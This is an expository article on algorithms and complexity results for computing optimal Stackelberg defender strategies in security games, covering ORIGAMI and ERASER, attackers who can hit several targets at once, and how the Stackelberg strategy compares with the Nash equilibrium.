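# Computing optimal Stackelberg strategies in security games with several simultaneous attacks or a limited defence budget

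## Up to 2010: one attack and a fixed number of guards

A security game is a game-theoretic model of a contest between a defender, who can guard only some of a set of targets, and an attacker, who chooses which target to hit. The defender might be an airport police force with a few dog teams and many terminals. If the force followed a fixed timetable, anyone who watched for a few weeks would learn which terminals are unguarded on which days, so it assigns the teams at random each day. The attacker can find out how often each terminal gets a team, but not which terminals have one today. The computational problem is to find the assignment probabilities that are best for the defender.

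By 2010, researchers could quickly solve games with one attack and a fixed number of guards. Later work let the attacker hit several targets at once or made the defender pay for protection out of a budget, and many of these versions are much harder to solve.

Practical security needs motivated this work. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise road checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November, as Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began limited use of a related program in October 2009.

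### Payoffs, commitment and ties

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) set out the standard model in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. An attack on target t gives the attacker A(t) and the defender D(t) if t is unguarded, and A′(t) and D′(t) if it is guarded. In their example, the attacker gets 30 from an unguarded target and −10 from a guarded one, while the defender gets −20 and 5.

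A guard never hurts the defender or helps the attacker. The two sides may otherwise value the targets differently, so the game is general-sum, unlike a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded, so a guard at a terminal that nobody attacks changes no one's payoff, and a second guard at a terminal that already has one adds nothing.

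One definite assignment of guards to targets is a pure strategy, and a probability distribution over such assignments is a mixed strategy. If the mixed strategy puts a guard at t with probability c(t), the coverage probability of t, then an attack on t gives the attacker an expected payoff of

a(t) = c(t)·A′(t) + (1 − c(t))·A(t)

and the defender one of

d(t) = c(t)·D′(t) + (1 − c(t))·D(t).

At a coverage of one half, an attack on the example target has an expected payoff of 10 for the attacker and −7.5 for the defender. At a coverage of three quarters, the attacker's expected payoff is zero.

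The defender moves first by fixing the mixed strategy, and the attacker responds after observing it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with two competing firms. The first mover can benefit from being observed. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives a small abstract game in which the leader picks a row and the follower a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

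| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower then does best with Left, and the leader gets 2. Up and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If the leader can commit to Down in advance, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. Committing to a mix of 49% Up and 51% Down is even better for the leader, because the follower still prefers Right and the leader's expected payoff rises to 3.49.

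At exactly 50% the follower is indifferent. By convention the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader gets 3.5. Without this convention the leader would have no best strategy, because it could always do slightly better by moving closer to 50% (49%, 49.9% and so on). The convention loses little realism, since a tiny shift of probability is usually enough to make the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants. The optimal Stackelberg strategy is the mixed strategy that is best for the defender under this rule. In a zero-sum game it coincides with the defender's Nash strategy and with the minimax strategy, which minimises the attacker's best achievable payoff.

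### One linear program for each attack

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute an optimal Stackelberg strategy for any two-player game whose payoffs can be listed in a table. The follower, here the attacker, never needs to randomise, because some single action is always a best response to a known mixed strategy. The defender can therefore take each of the attacker's actions in turn, find the best mixed strategy to which that action is a best response, and keep whichever of these strategies gives the defender the highest payoff.

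Each of these questions is a linear program (LP), the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Let p(s) be the probability of assignment s, and let d(s, t) and a(s, t) be the two sides' payoffs when the defender plays s and the attacker hits t. The program for target t* is:

- maximise Σ p(s)·d(s, t*), summing over all assignments s,
- subject to Σ p(s)·a(s, t) ≤ Σ p(s)·a(s, t*) for every target t,
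- with Σ p(s) = 1 and every p(s) ≥ 0.

The middle constraint ensures that t* is one of the attacker's best choices. For some targets no mixed strategy can do this, so their programs have no solution, but at least one program always has one.

In the small game above, let p be the probability that the leader plays Up. The follower is willing to play Left when p is at least one half, which gives the leader an expected payoff of 1 + p, at most 2. The follower is willing to play Right when p is at most one half, which gives the leader 3 + p, at most 3.5. The leader therefore chooses p = 1/2, and the follower plays Right.

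Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. In 2010 Korzhyk and colleagues had to add that nobody knew whether *strongly* polynomial time was possible, with a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on how many variables and constraints there are and not on how many digits the payoffs have. OpenAI settled that question in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm, which Huiberts discusses in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

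### Coverage probabilities in place of a list

The method has to list every assignment of guards to targets, and there are "n choose m" ways to place m identical guards on n targets. The dog patrols at Los Angeles had roughly 800 assignments, which a computer can list easily. With 100 targets and 10 guards there are 1.7 × 10¹³, and with 3,000 targets and 25 guards roughly 10⁶⁰. The LPs are still polynomial in the length of the list, but lists this long are impossible to write down.

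Kiekintveld and colleagues got around this by noticing how little of a mixed strategy affects the payoffs. When the attacker hits one target, all that matters is how likely that target is to have a guard. Take four targets and two guards. The defender could choose among all six pairs of targets with equal probability, or toss a coin between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding targets 3 and 4. Either way each target has a coverage of one half, and no single attack can tell the two schemes apart. So n coverage probabilities can replace the whole distribution over assignments. For identical guards the program for t* shrinks to this:

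- maximise d(t*),
- subject to a(t) ≤ a(t*) for every target t,
- with every c(t) between 0 and 1, and Σ c(t) ≤ m.

Kiekintveld and colleagues used ERASER, a single mixed-integer program (an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers). On random games with 20 targets and 5 guards, ERASER took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS, the solver behind ARMOR, lists every assignment and took 4.68 minutes on average. It ran out of memory at not much more than 20 targets, while ERASER solved games with 3,000.

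The defender still has to turn these probabilities into a roster each day. Suppose guard X should be at target 1 with probability 0.6 and at target 2 with probability 0.4, while guard Y should be at targets 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. If the defender drew each guard's post independently, both guards would be at target 2 one day in five, and the probability that it is covered would fall from the planned 0.9 to 0.7. Korzhyk and colleagues avoid such collisions with the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem. They put the probabilities in a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, then by the theorem the table is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in any row or column. Each of those tables is a roster that sends no two guards to the same target, and its weight is the probability of using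 it. In the example, the defender posts X at 1 and Y at 2 with probability 0.5, X at 1 and Y at 3 with probability 0.1, and X at 2 and Y at 3 with probability 0.4. The number of rosters grows only with the square of the number of guards plus targets, and a known algorithm finds them in polynomial time. The method also works when the guards differ in which targets they can cover.

### ORIGAMI

When the guards are identical and any of them can cover any target, Kiekintveld and colleagues' ORIGAMI algorithm finds the defender's optimal strategy without an LP solver. It lowers the attacker's best payoff step by step until the guards run out. The method assumes that a guard always strictly helps the defender and strictly hurts the attacker.

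To bring the attacker's expected payoff at target t down from A(t) to some level x, the defender needs a coverage of

c(t) = (A(t) − x) / (A(t) − A′(t)).

ORIGAMI sorts the targets by A(t) and starts with x at the highest value, where no coverage is necessary. It then lowers x to the next target's value, computes the coverage this requires on every target with A(t) above x, and repeats. The targets that tie for the attacker's best payoff make up the attack set, which gains a member at each step. Coverage on any other target would be wasted, since the attacker would not attack it anyway.

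Take three targets worth 6, 4 and 2 to the attacker without a guard and 0 with one, and a single guard.

| Attacker's best payoff | Coverage of target 1 | Coverage of target 2 | Coverage of target 3 | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 7/6 |

Lowering the attacker's expected payoff from 6 to 4 uses a third of the guard's time. Lowering it to 2 would take seven sixths of a guard in total, more than the defender has, so the method stops adding targets. It divides the remaining two thirds between targets 1 and 2 so that the attacker's expected payoffs from them stay equal. Each target's share of this remainder is proportional to 1/(A(t) − A′(t)), here 1/6 to 1/4, or 2 to 3. Target 1 ends with coverage 0.6 and target 2 with 0.4. The attacker expects 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from target 1 and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4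 from target 2, and does not choose target 3, which is worth only 2 even unguarded.

Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, derived a formula that confirms the result. If a guard reduces the attacker's payoff to zero and exactly k targets receive some coverage, the attacker's final payoff is k − m divided by the sum of 1/A(t) over those k targets. For k = 2, the payoff is 1/(1/6 + 1/4) = 2.4. For k = 3, it is about 2.18, which is more than target 3 is worth, so target 3 receives no coverage.

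ORIGAMI can also stop before it runs out of guards. If some target pays the attacker 3 even with a guard present, no amount of coverage can push the attacker's best payoff below 3, and spare guards achieve nothing. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the prose of the 2009 paper. The printed pseudocode appears to have the test for running out of guards the wrong way round.)

Surprisingly for a general-sum game, this procedure never uses the defender's own payoffs. Suppose the defender loses 10 if target 1 is attacked unguarded, 2 if target 2 is attacked unguarded, and nothing if the attacked target is guarded. The attacker is indifferent between the two targets and attacks target 2 by the tie-breaking rule, so the defender's expected payoff is −1.2. To do better, the defender would need more coverage on target 2, which must come from target 1 because the guard is fully in use. The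 attacker would then strictly prefer target 1. The same argument applies to any target in the attack set, so minimising the attacker's payoff, with as many ties as possible, is also best for the defender. The argument relies on the attacker choosing exactly one target and fails once the attacker can choose several.

ORIGAMI solved games with 3,000 targets in seconds, while ERASER needed 13.3 minutes. ORIGAMI also solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in about an hour and a half on hardware of the time. Its running time grows with the square of the number of targets, n. Lerma and colleagues reduced this to n·log(n) in general, and to linear time when a guard reduces the attacker's payoff to zero.

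### What "hard" means

Many variants of the game probably have no such methods because they are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, which turns any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. Whether NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026 according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). An NP-hardness proof is therefore strong evidence that no method is both fast and exact on every instance, though some methods may still be fast on the instances people meet in practice.

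The knapsack problem is the standard example for budgets. Given items with values and weights, choose the set with the greatest total value whose total weight stays within a limit. The problem is NP-hard, but one algorithm solves it quickly when the limit is small. It fills in a table of the best value attainable for every whole-number weight up to the limit, adding one item at a time. With 50 items and a limit of 1,000, the table has about 50,000 entries, few enough to compute quickly. With a 30-digit limit, the table would need more than 10²⁹ columns, even though the limit takes only 30 symbols to write down. An algorithm that is fast as long as the numbers are small is called pseudopolynomial. Knapsack is called weakly NP-hard because its hardness depends on large numbers, and such problems can still have a pseudopolynomial algorithm.

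Another option is to accept a solution that is good but not necessarily optimal. An algorithm has an approximation ratio of 1/2 if it achieves at least half of the best possible value on every instance. When the goal is to minimize a cost, a ratio of 2 means that the solution's cost is never more than twice the minimum. Packing a knapsack greedily by value per unit of weight can give a result far below the optimum, because a small item with a high value per unit of weight may leave no room for a large, valuable one. Taking the better of the greedy packing and the single most valuable item that fits guarantees a ratio of 1/2.

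### The 2010 complexity table

An air marshal who flies out to Europe has to fly back, so one marshal covers two flights. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource covers together, and Korzhyk and colleagues showed how the size of the schedules affects how hard the game is to solve. Resources are "different" if they cannot all take the same schedules. In the bipartite case, the targets fall into two groups, such as outbound and return flights, and every two-target schedule contains one target from each group.

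| | Size 1 | Size up to 2, bipartite | Size up to 2, any pairs | Size 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical resources | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Different resources | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the hard cases, the step from probabilities to rosters can fail. For example, four targets might lie at the corners of a square, with one guard who can cover the top or bottom pair and another who can cover the left or right pair. If each guard spends half the time on each pair, the coverage probabilities for each corner add up to 1. But any top or bottom pair shares a corner with any left or right pair, so the guards can cover at most three corners at once, and no roster can achieve the coverage that the LP returns.

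No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this case unless P equals NP. Korzhyk (2013), in his dissertation *Security Games*, gives the full reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Each variable becomes a ring of targets that the guards can cover completely in only two ways, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a pair of targets that only a suitable leftover guard can cover. The defender can protect every target exactly when the formula has a solution.

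The proof is shorter for schedules of size 3. It is a reduction from exact cover by triples, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a target, each triple becomes a schedule, and the defender has a third as many guards as there are targets. The defender can cover every target with certainty if and only if an exact cover exists.

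The case of identical resources with arbitrary pairs can be solved in polynomial time, which is surprising because here too the guards may be unable to deliver the coverage computed by the compact LP. Suppose three guards protect six targets arranged as two separate triangles, and each side of a triangle is a schedule. The compact LP again gives full coverage, but the guards can reach only five targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues returned to the enormous LP with one variable per assignment and solved its dual, which has only n + 1 variables but one constraint for every assignment. A solver can start with a few of these constraints and repeatedly add one that its current answer violates. Finding the most violated constraint means giving each target a weight and choosing the m schedules that cover the greatest total weight. With pairs, this is close to the classical matching problem and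 can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole LP can be too. With triples, the same subproblem is NP-hard because it contains exact cover.

All the problems marked NP-hard in the table remain so even in zero-sum games with payoffs of only 0 and 1. The difficulty therefore comes from fitting schedules together, not from conflicting valuations or large numbers. The table also applies to Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Zhengyu Yin and others that in all these games an optimal Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender, so the defender can play it whether or not the attacker is watching.

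Every entry is for a single attack and a fixed stock of resources. Korzhyk and colleagues thought a fixed stock was realistic in the short term, but noted that long-term planning might require a model in which the defender can obtain more at a cost.

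## 2010 to 2011: letting the attacker strike several targets

Korzhyk points out that the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2008 attacks in Mumbai each hit several places at once, which a model with a single attack cannot represent. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) gave the attacker several resources, each of which can hit one target. The article expands a 2010 conference paper by the same five researchers. They wanted to know whether a strategy designed for an attacker who observes the defender's strategy also works well against one who doesn't. It almost always does when there is one attack, but often doesn't when there are two or more.

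### The model with several attacks

The defender has m identical guards, each of whom can cover any one target, and the attacker can hit L targets. Both m and L are smaller than n, the number of targets. Attacking or guarding the same target twice has the same effect as doing so once.

Utility is additive: each side's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the targets that the attacker hits. Let q(t) be the probability that the attacker hits target t. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to L. With a(t) and d(t) as before, the expected payoffs are

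attacker: Σ q(t)·a(t)

defender: Σ q(t)·d(t).

Because payoffs are added across targets, the coverage probabilities are still all that matters about the defender's plan. Take again the four targets and two guards, and suppose the attacker hits targets 1 and 2. If the defender tosses a coin between guarding 1 and 2 and guarding 3 and 4, both attacks meet no guard half the time. If the defender picks one of the six pairs at random, this happens only one time in six. But under both plans each target is guarded half the time, so on average one of the two attacks meets no guard, and the expected sum is the same. The difference between the plans would matter if losing both targets were worse than the two losses combined, as with the only two bridges to an island, but additive utility rules out such cases.

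If the attacker knows the coverage probabilities, its best response is to attack the L targets with the highest a(t), choosing freely among any tied for Lth place. If the defender knows the attack probabilities, its best response is to guard the m targets with the highest q(t)·(D′(t) − D(t)), which is the amount a guard at t adds to the defender's expected payoff.

The method of solving one LP per attack also works for several attacks, with one LP for each set of L targets. Each LP maximises the sum of d(t) over its set while making every target in the set at least as attractive to the attacker as every target outside it. With 100 targets, two attacks require 4,950 LPs, which a computer can manage, but ten attacks require 1.7 × 10¹³, which is too many to solve.

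### Why one attack was a special case

The 2010 result that the defender's optimal Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies holds for one attack, provided that any subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, so a guard who could cover two targets must be free to cover only one of them. Games in which each guard covers a single target always meet this condition, but the air marshals' round trips do not. In principle a marshal could fly one leg as a civilian, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene if that flight were hijacked.

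Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved the result in two steps. They first showed that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, even though the game is general-sum. In a Nash equilibrium with one attack, all the targets that the attacker might hit tie for the attacker's highest payoff, so the attacker is indifferent to how the attack probabilities are divided among them. Each probability q(t) can therefore be multiplied by the ratio of the defender's gain from a guard at t to the attacker's loss, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With these new probabilities, the defender has the same incentives in a zero-sum game, where the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, as in the original game with the old ones. The two games thus have the same Nash strategies for the defender, which in a zero-sum game are the minimax strategies.

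The second step shows that an optimal Stackelberg strategy is also minimax. Suppose one were not, so that the attacker's best payoff was higher than the minimum the defender could hold it to. The defender could then start from a minimax strategy and withdraw a little coverage from the targets in the supposed optimum's attack set, until those targets again tied for the attacker's best payoff, now just above the minimum. Each of them would still have more coverage than under the supposed optimum, so the defender would do better, a contradiction. The condition on schedules lets the defender withdraw coverage from one target at a time.

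Without that condition, the result can fail even with one attack. In one of the article's examples, a single guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if it is covered and 9 if not, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if it is covered and −3 if not. The attacker has no interest in targets 3 and 4. If the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, the defender should send the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then equally attractive, so the attacker chooses target 1 under the tie-breaking rule and the defender gets 9.5 on average. If the attacker can't observe the strategy, guarding targets 3 and 4 doesn't help the defender. The guard therefore always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

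### How several attacks break the link

The rescaling in the first step relies on the attacker being indifferent among the targets it attacks. But an attacker with several resources may strictly prefer some targets to the rest and attack them with certainty. Rescaling would change the probabilities of those attacks, and the resulting strategy would no longer be a best response.

Korzhyk illustrates this with two targets, two attacks and one guard. The attacker will hit both targets whatever the defender does. Suppose a guard at target 1 lowers the attacker's payoff by 5 and raises the defender's by 1, while a guard at target 2 lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and raises the defender's by 4. The minimax strategy puts the guard at target 1, where it reduces the attacker's payoff most. But since the defender cannot deter either attack, guarding target 2 is both the Nash strategy and the optimal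 Stackelberg strategy. An algorithm like ORIGAMI, which does not use the defender's payoffs, can therefore no longer be correct in general.

The Stackelberg and Nash strategies are the same in this example, but they differ when the defender can influence which targets the attacker picks. The following game from the 2011 article has three targets, one guard and two attacks.

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
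|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender, and a guard there hardly softens it. If the attacker observes the defender's strategy, the guard is useful at target 1 as a deterrent. The defender needs enough coverage there to push both attacks onto targets 2 and 3, and should divide whatever is left between those two. If each of them has coverage c, target 1 has 1 − 2c, and the attacker is willing to leave target 1 alone as long as

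3 − 2(1 − 2c) ≤ 2 − 2c,

which means that c can be at most 1/6. The optimal Stackelberg strategy therefore has coverage 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three targets pay the attacker 5/3, the attacker breaks the tie by hitting 2 and 3, and the defender's expected payoff is −5. (A caption in the article gives the strategy as full coverage of target 1, which would yield only −6. The main text has the correct figures.)

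If the attacker cannot observe the strategy, coverage has no deterrent effect. Because the attacker hits two of the three targets, whichever of targets 2 and 3 is likelier to be attacked is hit with a probability of at least one half. A guard there saves the defender at least 1.5 on average, while a guard at target 1 never saves more than 1. In every Nash equilibrium, the defender therefore leaves target 1 unguarded and the attacker always hits it. The defender guards targets 2 and 3 with a probability of one half each, the attacker chooses between them with the same probabilities for the second attack, and the defender's expected payoff is −12.5.

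The article gives small games that cover every way the strategies can agree or differ. Each game has one guard, and each entry lists the targets' coverage probabilities in order. With one attack, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies are always the same, so they share a column. The game above is in the third row.

| What changes with two attacks | One attack, both strategies | Two attacks, Stackelberg | Two attacks, Nash |
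|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Both, in the same way | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Only Nash | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only Stackelberg | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Both, in different ways | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |

In the first row, the three targets are interchangeable. With one attack, the attacker's Nash strategy is to hit each target with probability 1/3, and with two attacks the attacker can double these probabilities. More generally, if the optimal Stackelberg strategy is the same with L attacks as with one, and multiplying the one-attack Nash probabilities by L leaves none of them above 1, then that strategy is still a Nash strategy with L attacks. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the second row fails it and the Stackelberg and Nash strategies still agree.

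### How often the strategies differ

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues also measured how common the problem is in random games. For each combination of settings, they generated 1,000 games with 10 targets. They drew each side's two payoffs for a target at random from the whole numbers between −10 and 10, requiring that a guard help the defender and hurt the attacker. They varied the number of attacks from one to three, and also varied the number of guards and the number and size of the schedules.

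For each game, they computed an optimal Stackelberg strategy with DOBSS, then used a second linear program to look for an attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it. The attacker strategy may use only sets of targets that are best responses to the defender's coverage, and the defender must not be able to do better against it by assigning guards differently. If the program has no solution, the Stackelberg strategy is not a Nash strategy.

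With one attack and single-target schedules, the Stackelberg strategy was always a Nash strategy, as the theorem requires. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, it failed to be one in fewer than 6% of games, and that share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. This is reassuring for the air marshals, who have many short schedules. Failures were much more common with two attacks than with one, and with two or three attacks they occurred in many games across a wide range of numbers of guards and schedules. The number of guards had no consistent effect. The failure rate must eventually fall as attacks are added, because an attacker who can hit all ten targets has only one possible action, which leaves nothing to deter.

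These frequencies probably do not carry over directly to real security problems. The two sides' payoffs in the random games were independent, whereas losing a target that terrorists value highly would usually hurt the defender badly. The closer a game is to zero-sum, the less reason there is to expect a gap. The check also covered only the one Stackelberg strategy that DOBSS returned, and another might have passed in games that have several.

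### A defender who does not know whether anyone is watching

Undercover officers are hard to observe, and some attackers will not bother with surveillance. The 2011 article therefore models a larger game in which the defender chooses a mixed strategy without knowing whether the attacker will see it. The attacker sees it with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about it.

If a strategy is both an optimal Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy, the defender can use it whatever p is. It is the best strategy to commit to if the attacker is watching, and a best response to the attacker's Nash strategy if the attacker is not. The defender therefore does not need to estimate p when there is one attack and schedules are flexible, but often does when there are several attacks.

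In the three-target game above, the defender's expected payoffs are as follows, if an attacker who sees nothing plays the Nash strategy.

| | Attacker observes | Attacker does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg strategy | −5 | −12.83 |
| Nash strategy | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The Stackelberg strategy gains 7.5 points if the attacker is watching and loses a third of a point otherwise, so it is better whenever p is above about 4%. The threshold is this low because deterrence gains the defender a lot in this game and guarding target 1 loses the defender little. The comparison also holds the behaviour of an attacker who isn't watching fixed, although a real attacker would try to guess which strategy the defender had chosen.

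A full solution has to allow for that guessing, and it can be unlike either simple strategy. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives this abstract game, again with the leader's payoff first.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader plays Up and Down equally often and gets 0.5. If the follower observes the leader's strategy, the leader can play Up with probability 8/9, which leads the follower to choose Far left and gives the leader 9 1/9. Playing Down with probability 8/9 gives the leader the same payoff, with the follower choosing the column at the opposite end of the table.

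Suppose the follower observes the leader's strategy 99% of the time. The leader should use one of these two lopsided strategies, and in equilibrium tosses a coin to choose between them. If the leader always used the one that favours Up, a follower who saw nothing would play Far left, and the leader would then do better with the one that favours Down. Tossing a coin between the two is different from playing Up and Down equally often, because a follower who is watching sees which lopsided strategy the leader is using. A police force could do something similar by picking one of two patrol plans at random and keeping to it long enough for observers to learn it.

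The leader has infinitely many mixed strategies, so no solver can list them all. The algorithm of Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr starts with a few and finds a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those. It then computes the leader's best reply among all mixed strategies, using one LP for each follower action as in the ordinary Stackelberg problem, but with payoffs weighted by p and 1 − p. If this reply is an improvement, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats. They proved that the algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds, and in their experiments it needed only a few extra strategies.

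The algorithm relies on a Nash solver and a Stackelberg solver. For security games with several attacks, computing a Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time, but finding an optimal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard.

### Zero-sum games stay easy

These difficulties do not arise in zero-sum games, because the minimax strategy is optimal however many targets the attacker can hit. The defender only has to minimise the attacker's highest total payoff, which is the sum of the L largest values of a(t).

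Written out directly, this would need one constraint for every set of L targets. A standard trick avoids the list. Choose any number θ. For any set S of L targets, the sum of a(t) over S equals L·θ plus the sum of a(t) − θ over S. Dropping the negative differences and adding the positive ones from outside S can only increase the result. So the attacker's total is never more than

L·θ + Σ max(a(t) − θ, 0),

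with the sum over all n targets. If θ is the L-th largest payoff, the two are equal. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and two attacks, for example, θ = 3 gives 6 + 2 = 8, which is indeed 5 + 3, while θ = 4 gives 9. The sum of the L largest payoffs is therefore the smallest value that this expression can take, and the defender can minimise over θ and the coverage probabilities together:

- minimise L·θ + Σ z(t),
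- subject to z(t) ≥ a(t) − θ and z(t) ≥ 0 for every target t,
- with every c(t) between 0 and 1, and Σ c(t) ≤ m.

This is a single LP with 2n + 1 variables, and its size does not depend on L.

In the earlier ORIGAMI example, the targets are worth 6, 4 and 2, and the defender has one guard. Suppose the attacker now has two attacks. The best coverage against one attack was 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which gives the attacker payoffs of 2.4, 2.4 and 2, so two attacks yield 4.8. The defender can reduce this total by moving some coverage from target 2 to target 1, because each unit moved lowers the attacker's payoff by 6 at target 1 and raises it by only 4 at target 2. This helps until the payoff at target 1 falls to 2. Beyond that point, the attacker would switch from target 1 to target 3. The coverage is then 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the payoffs are 2, 8/3 and 2, and the attacker's total is 14/3, or about 4.67.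 In the LP, this solution has θ = 2, with z(2) = 2/3 and the other two z(t) equal to zero.

To see that no defence plan can do better, suppose the attacker hits target 1 with probability 2/3, target 2 for certain and target 3 with probability 1/3. Without a guard, these attacks would be worth 4 + 4 + 2/3 on average. A guard at target 1 or target 2 reduces this by 4, and a guard at target 3 reduces it by less, so the attacker gets at least 14/3 on average wherever the guard goes.

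Later work solved the zero-sum game without an LP solver. *On Security Games with Additive Utility* (Emadi and Bhattacharya, 2019) gave an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of targets. *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (Emadi and Bhattacharya, 2020) reduced this to linear time for targets already sorted by value and guards who protect a target completely. It showed that the problem amounts to minimising the sum of the largest functions in a set, and derived the form that optimal strategies must take.

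The attacker's strategy in the example has the form they describe. On the most valuable targets, the attack probability is inversely proportional to the target's value, so a guard saves the same amount at each of them, which here is 4 (2/3 × 6 at target 1 and 1 × 4 at target 2). The attacker may hit some less valuable targets with certainty or with whatever probability is left over, and ignores the rest. Only a few combinations of cut-off points can satisfy the resulting conditions, and the algorithm finds them in one pass instead of trying every pair.

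*Additive Security Games* (Bhattacharya, 2022) sorts the possible Nash equilibria of general-sum games with additive utility into seven types. For each type, it gives explicit formulas for when the equilibrium can occur and for each side's expected utility.

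## 2011: a fast algorithm for the Nash equilibrium

When the attacker can hit several targets and the two sides value them differently, the defender's minimax strategy may not be a Nash strategy. If the attacker cannot observe the patrols, the defender then needs another way to find an equilibrium, and results for general games offer little hope of a fast method. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) compares the Stackelberg and Nash problems for games whose payoffs are listed in a table. An optimal Stackelberg strategy can be found by solving a set of LPs, but finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Like NP-hardness, PPAD-completeness usually leads computer scientists to stop looking for a polynomial-time algorithm. The best-known method for finding a Nash equilibrium, the Lemke-Howson algorithm, takes exponential time on some games.

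In security games with several attacks, the order of difficulty is reversed. In *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (2011), Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr proved that the optimal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard to compute and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a Nash equilibrium. They used the model described above, with m identical guards, L attacks, n targets and additive utility. Korzhyk gives the full algorithm in his dissertation.

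### Two thresholds

The attacker's best response to a known coverage follows a threshold θ. The attacker hits every target with a(t) above θ for certain, never hits a target with a(t) below θ, and may divide the remaining attacks in any way among the targets where a(t) equals θ.

The defender's best response has the same form. Let v(t) = q(t)·(D′(t) − D(t)) be the defender's gain from guarding target t. For some threshold φ, the defender fully covers every target where v(t) is above φ, leaves every target where it is below φ unguarded, and may divide the remaining coverage freely among targets where v(t) equals φ. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both thresholds exist.

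In the equilibrium of the three-target game from the previous section, for example, the defender covers targets 2 and 3 half the time each, and the attacker always attacks target 1 and attacks each of the others half the time. The attacker's payoffs at the three targets are 3, 1 and 1, so θ is 1, and the payoff at target 1 is above it. A guard is worth 1 at target 1 and 1.5 at each of the other two, so φ is 1.5, and the guard's value at target 1 is below it.

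The defender's payoffs enter these conditions only through the difference D′(t) − D(t). For target 1, this means that only the amount by which a guard would reduce the harm from an attack matters, not how bad the attack would be. This is why Nash strategies ignore deterrence. It also makes the equilibrium easier to compute because, given θ and φ, one can check each target separately.

### Adding guards a little at a time

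The algorithm starts with a game in which the defender has no guards, so in equilibrium the attacker hits the L targets with the highest unguarded payoffs. It then increases the number of guards continuously from zero to m and adjusts both strategies so that they remain an equilibrium throughout. The number of guards can be fractional along the way because only the coverage probabilities matter. With 1.6 guards, for example, these probabilities add up to 1.6.

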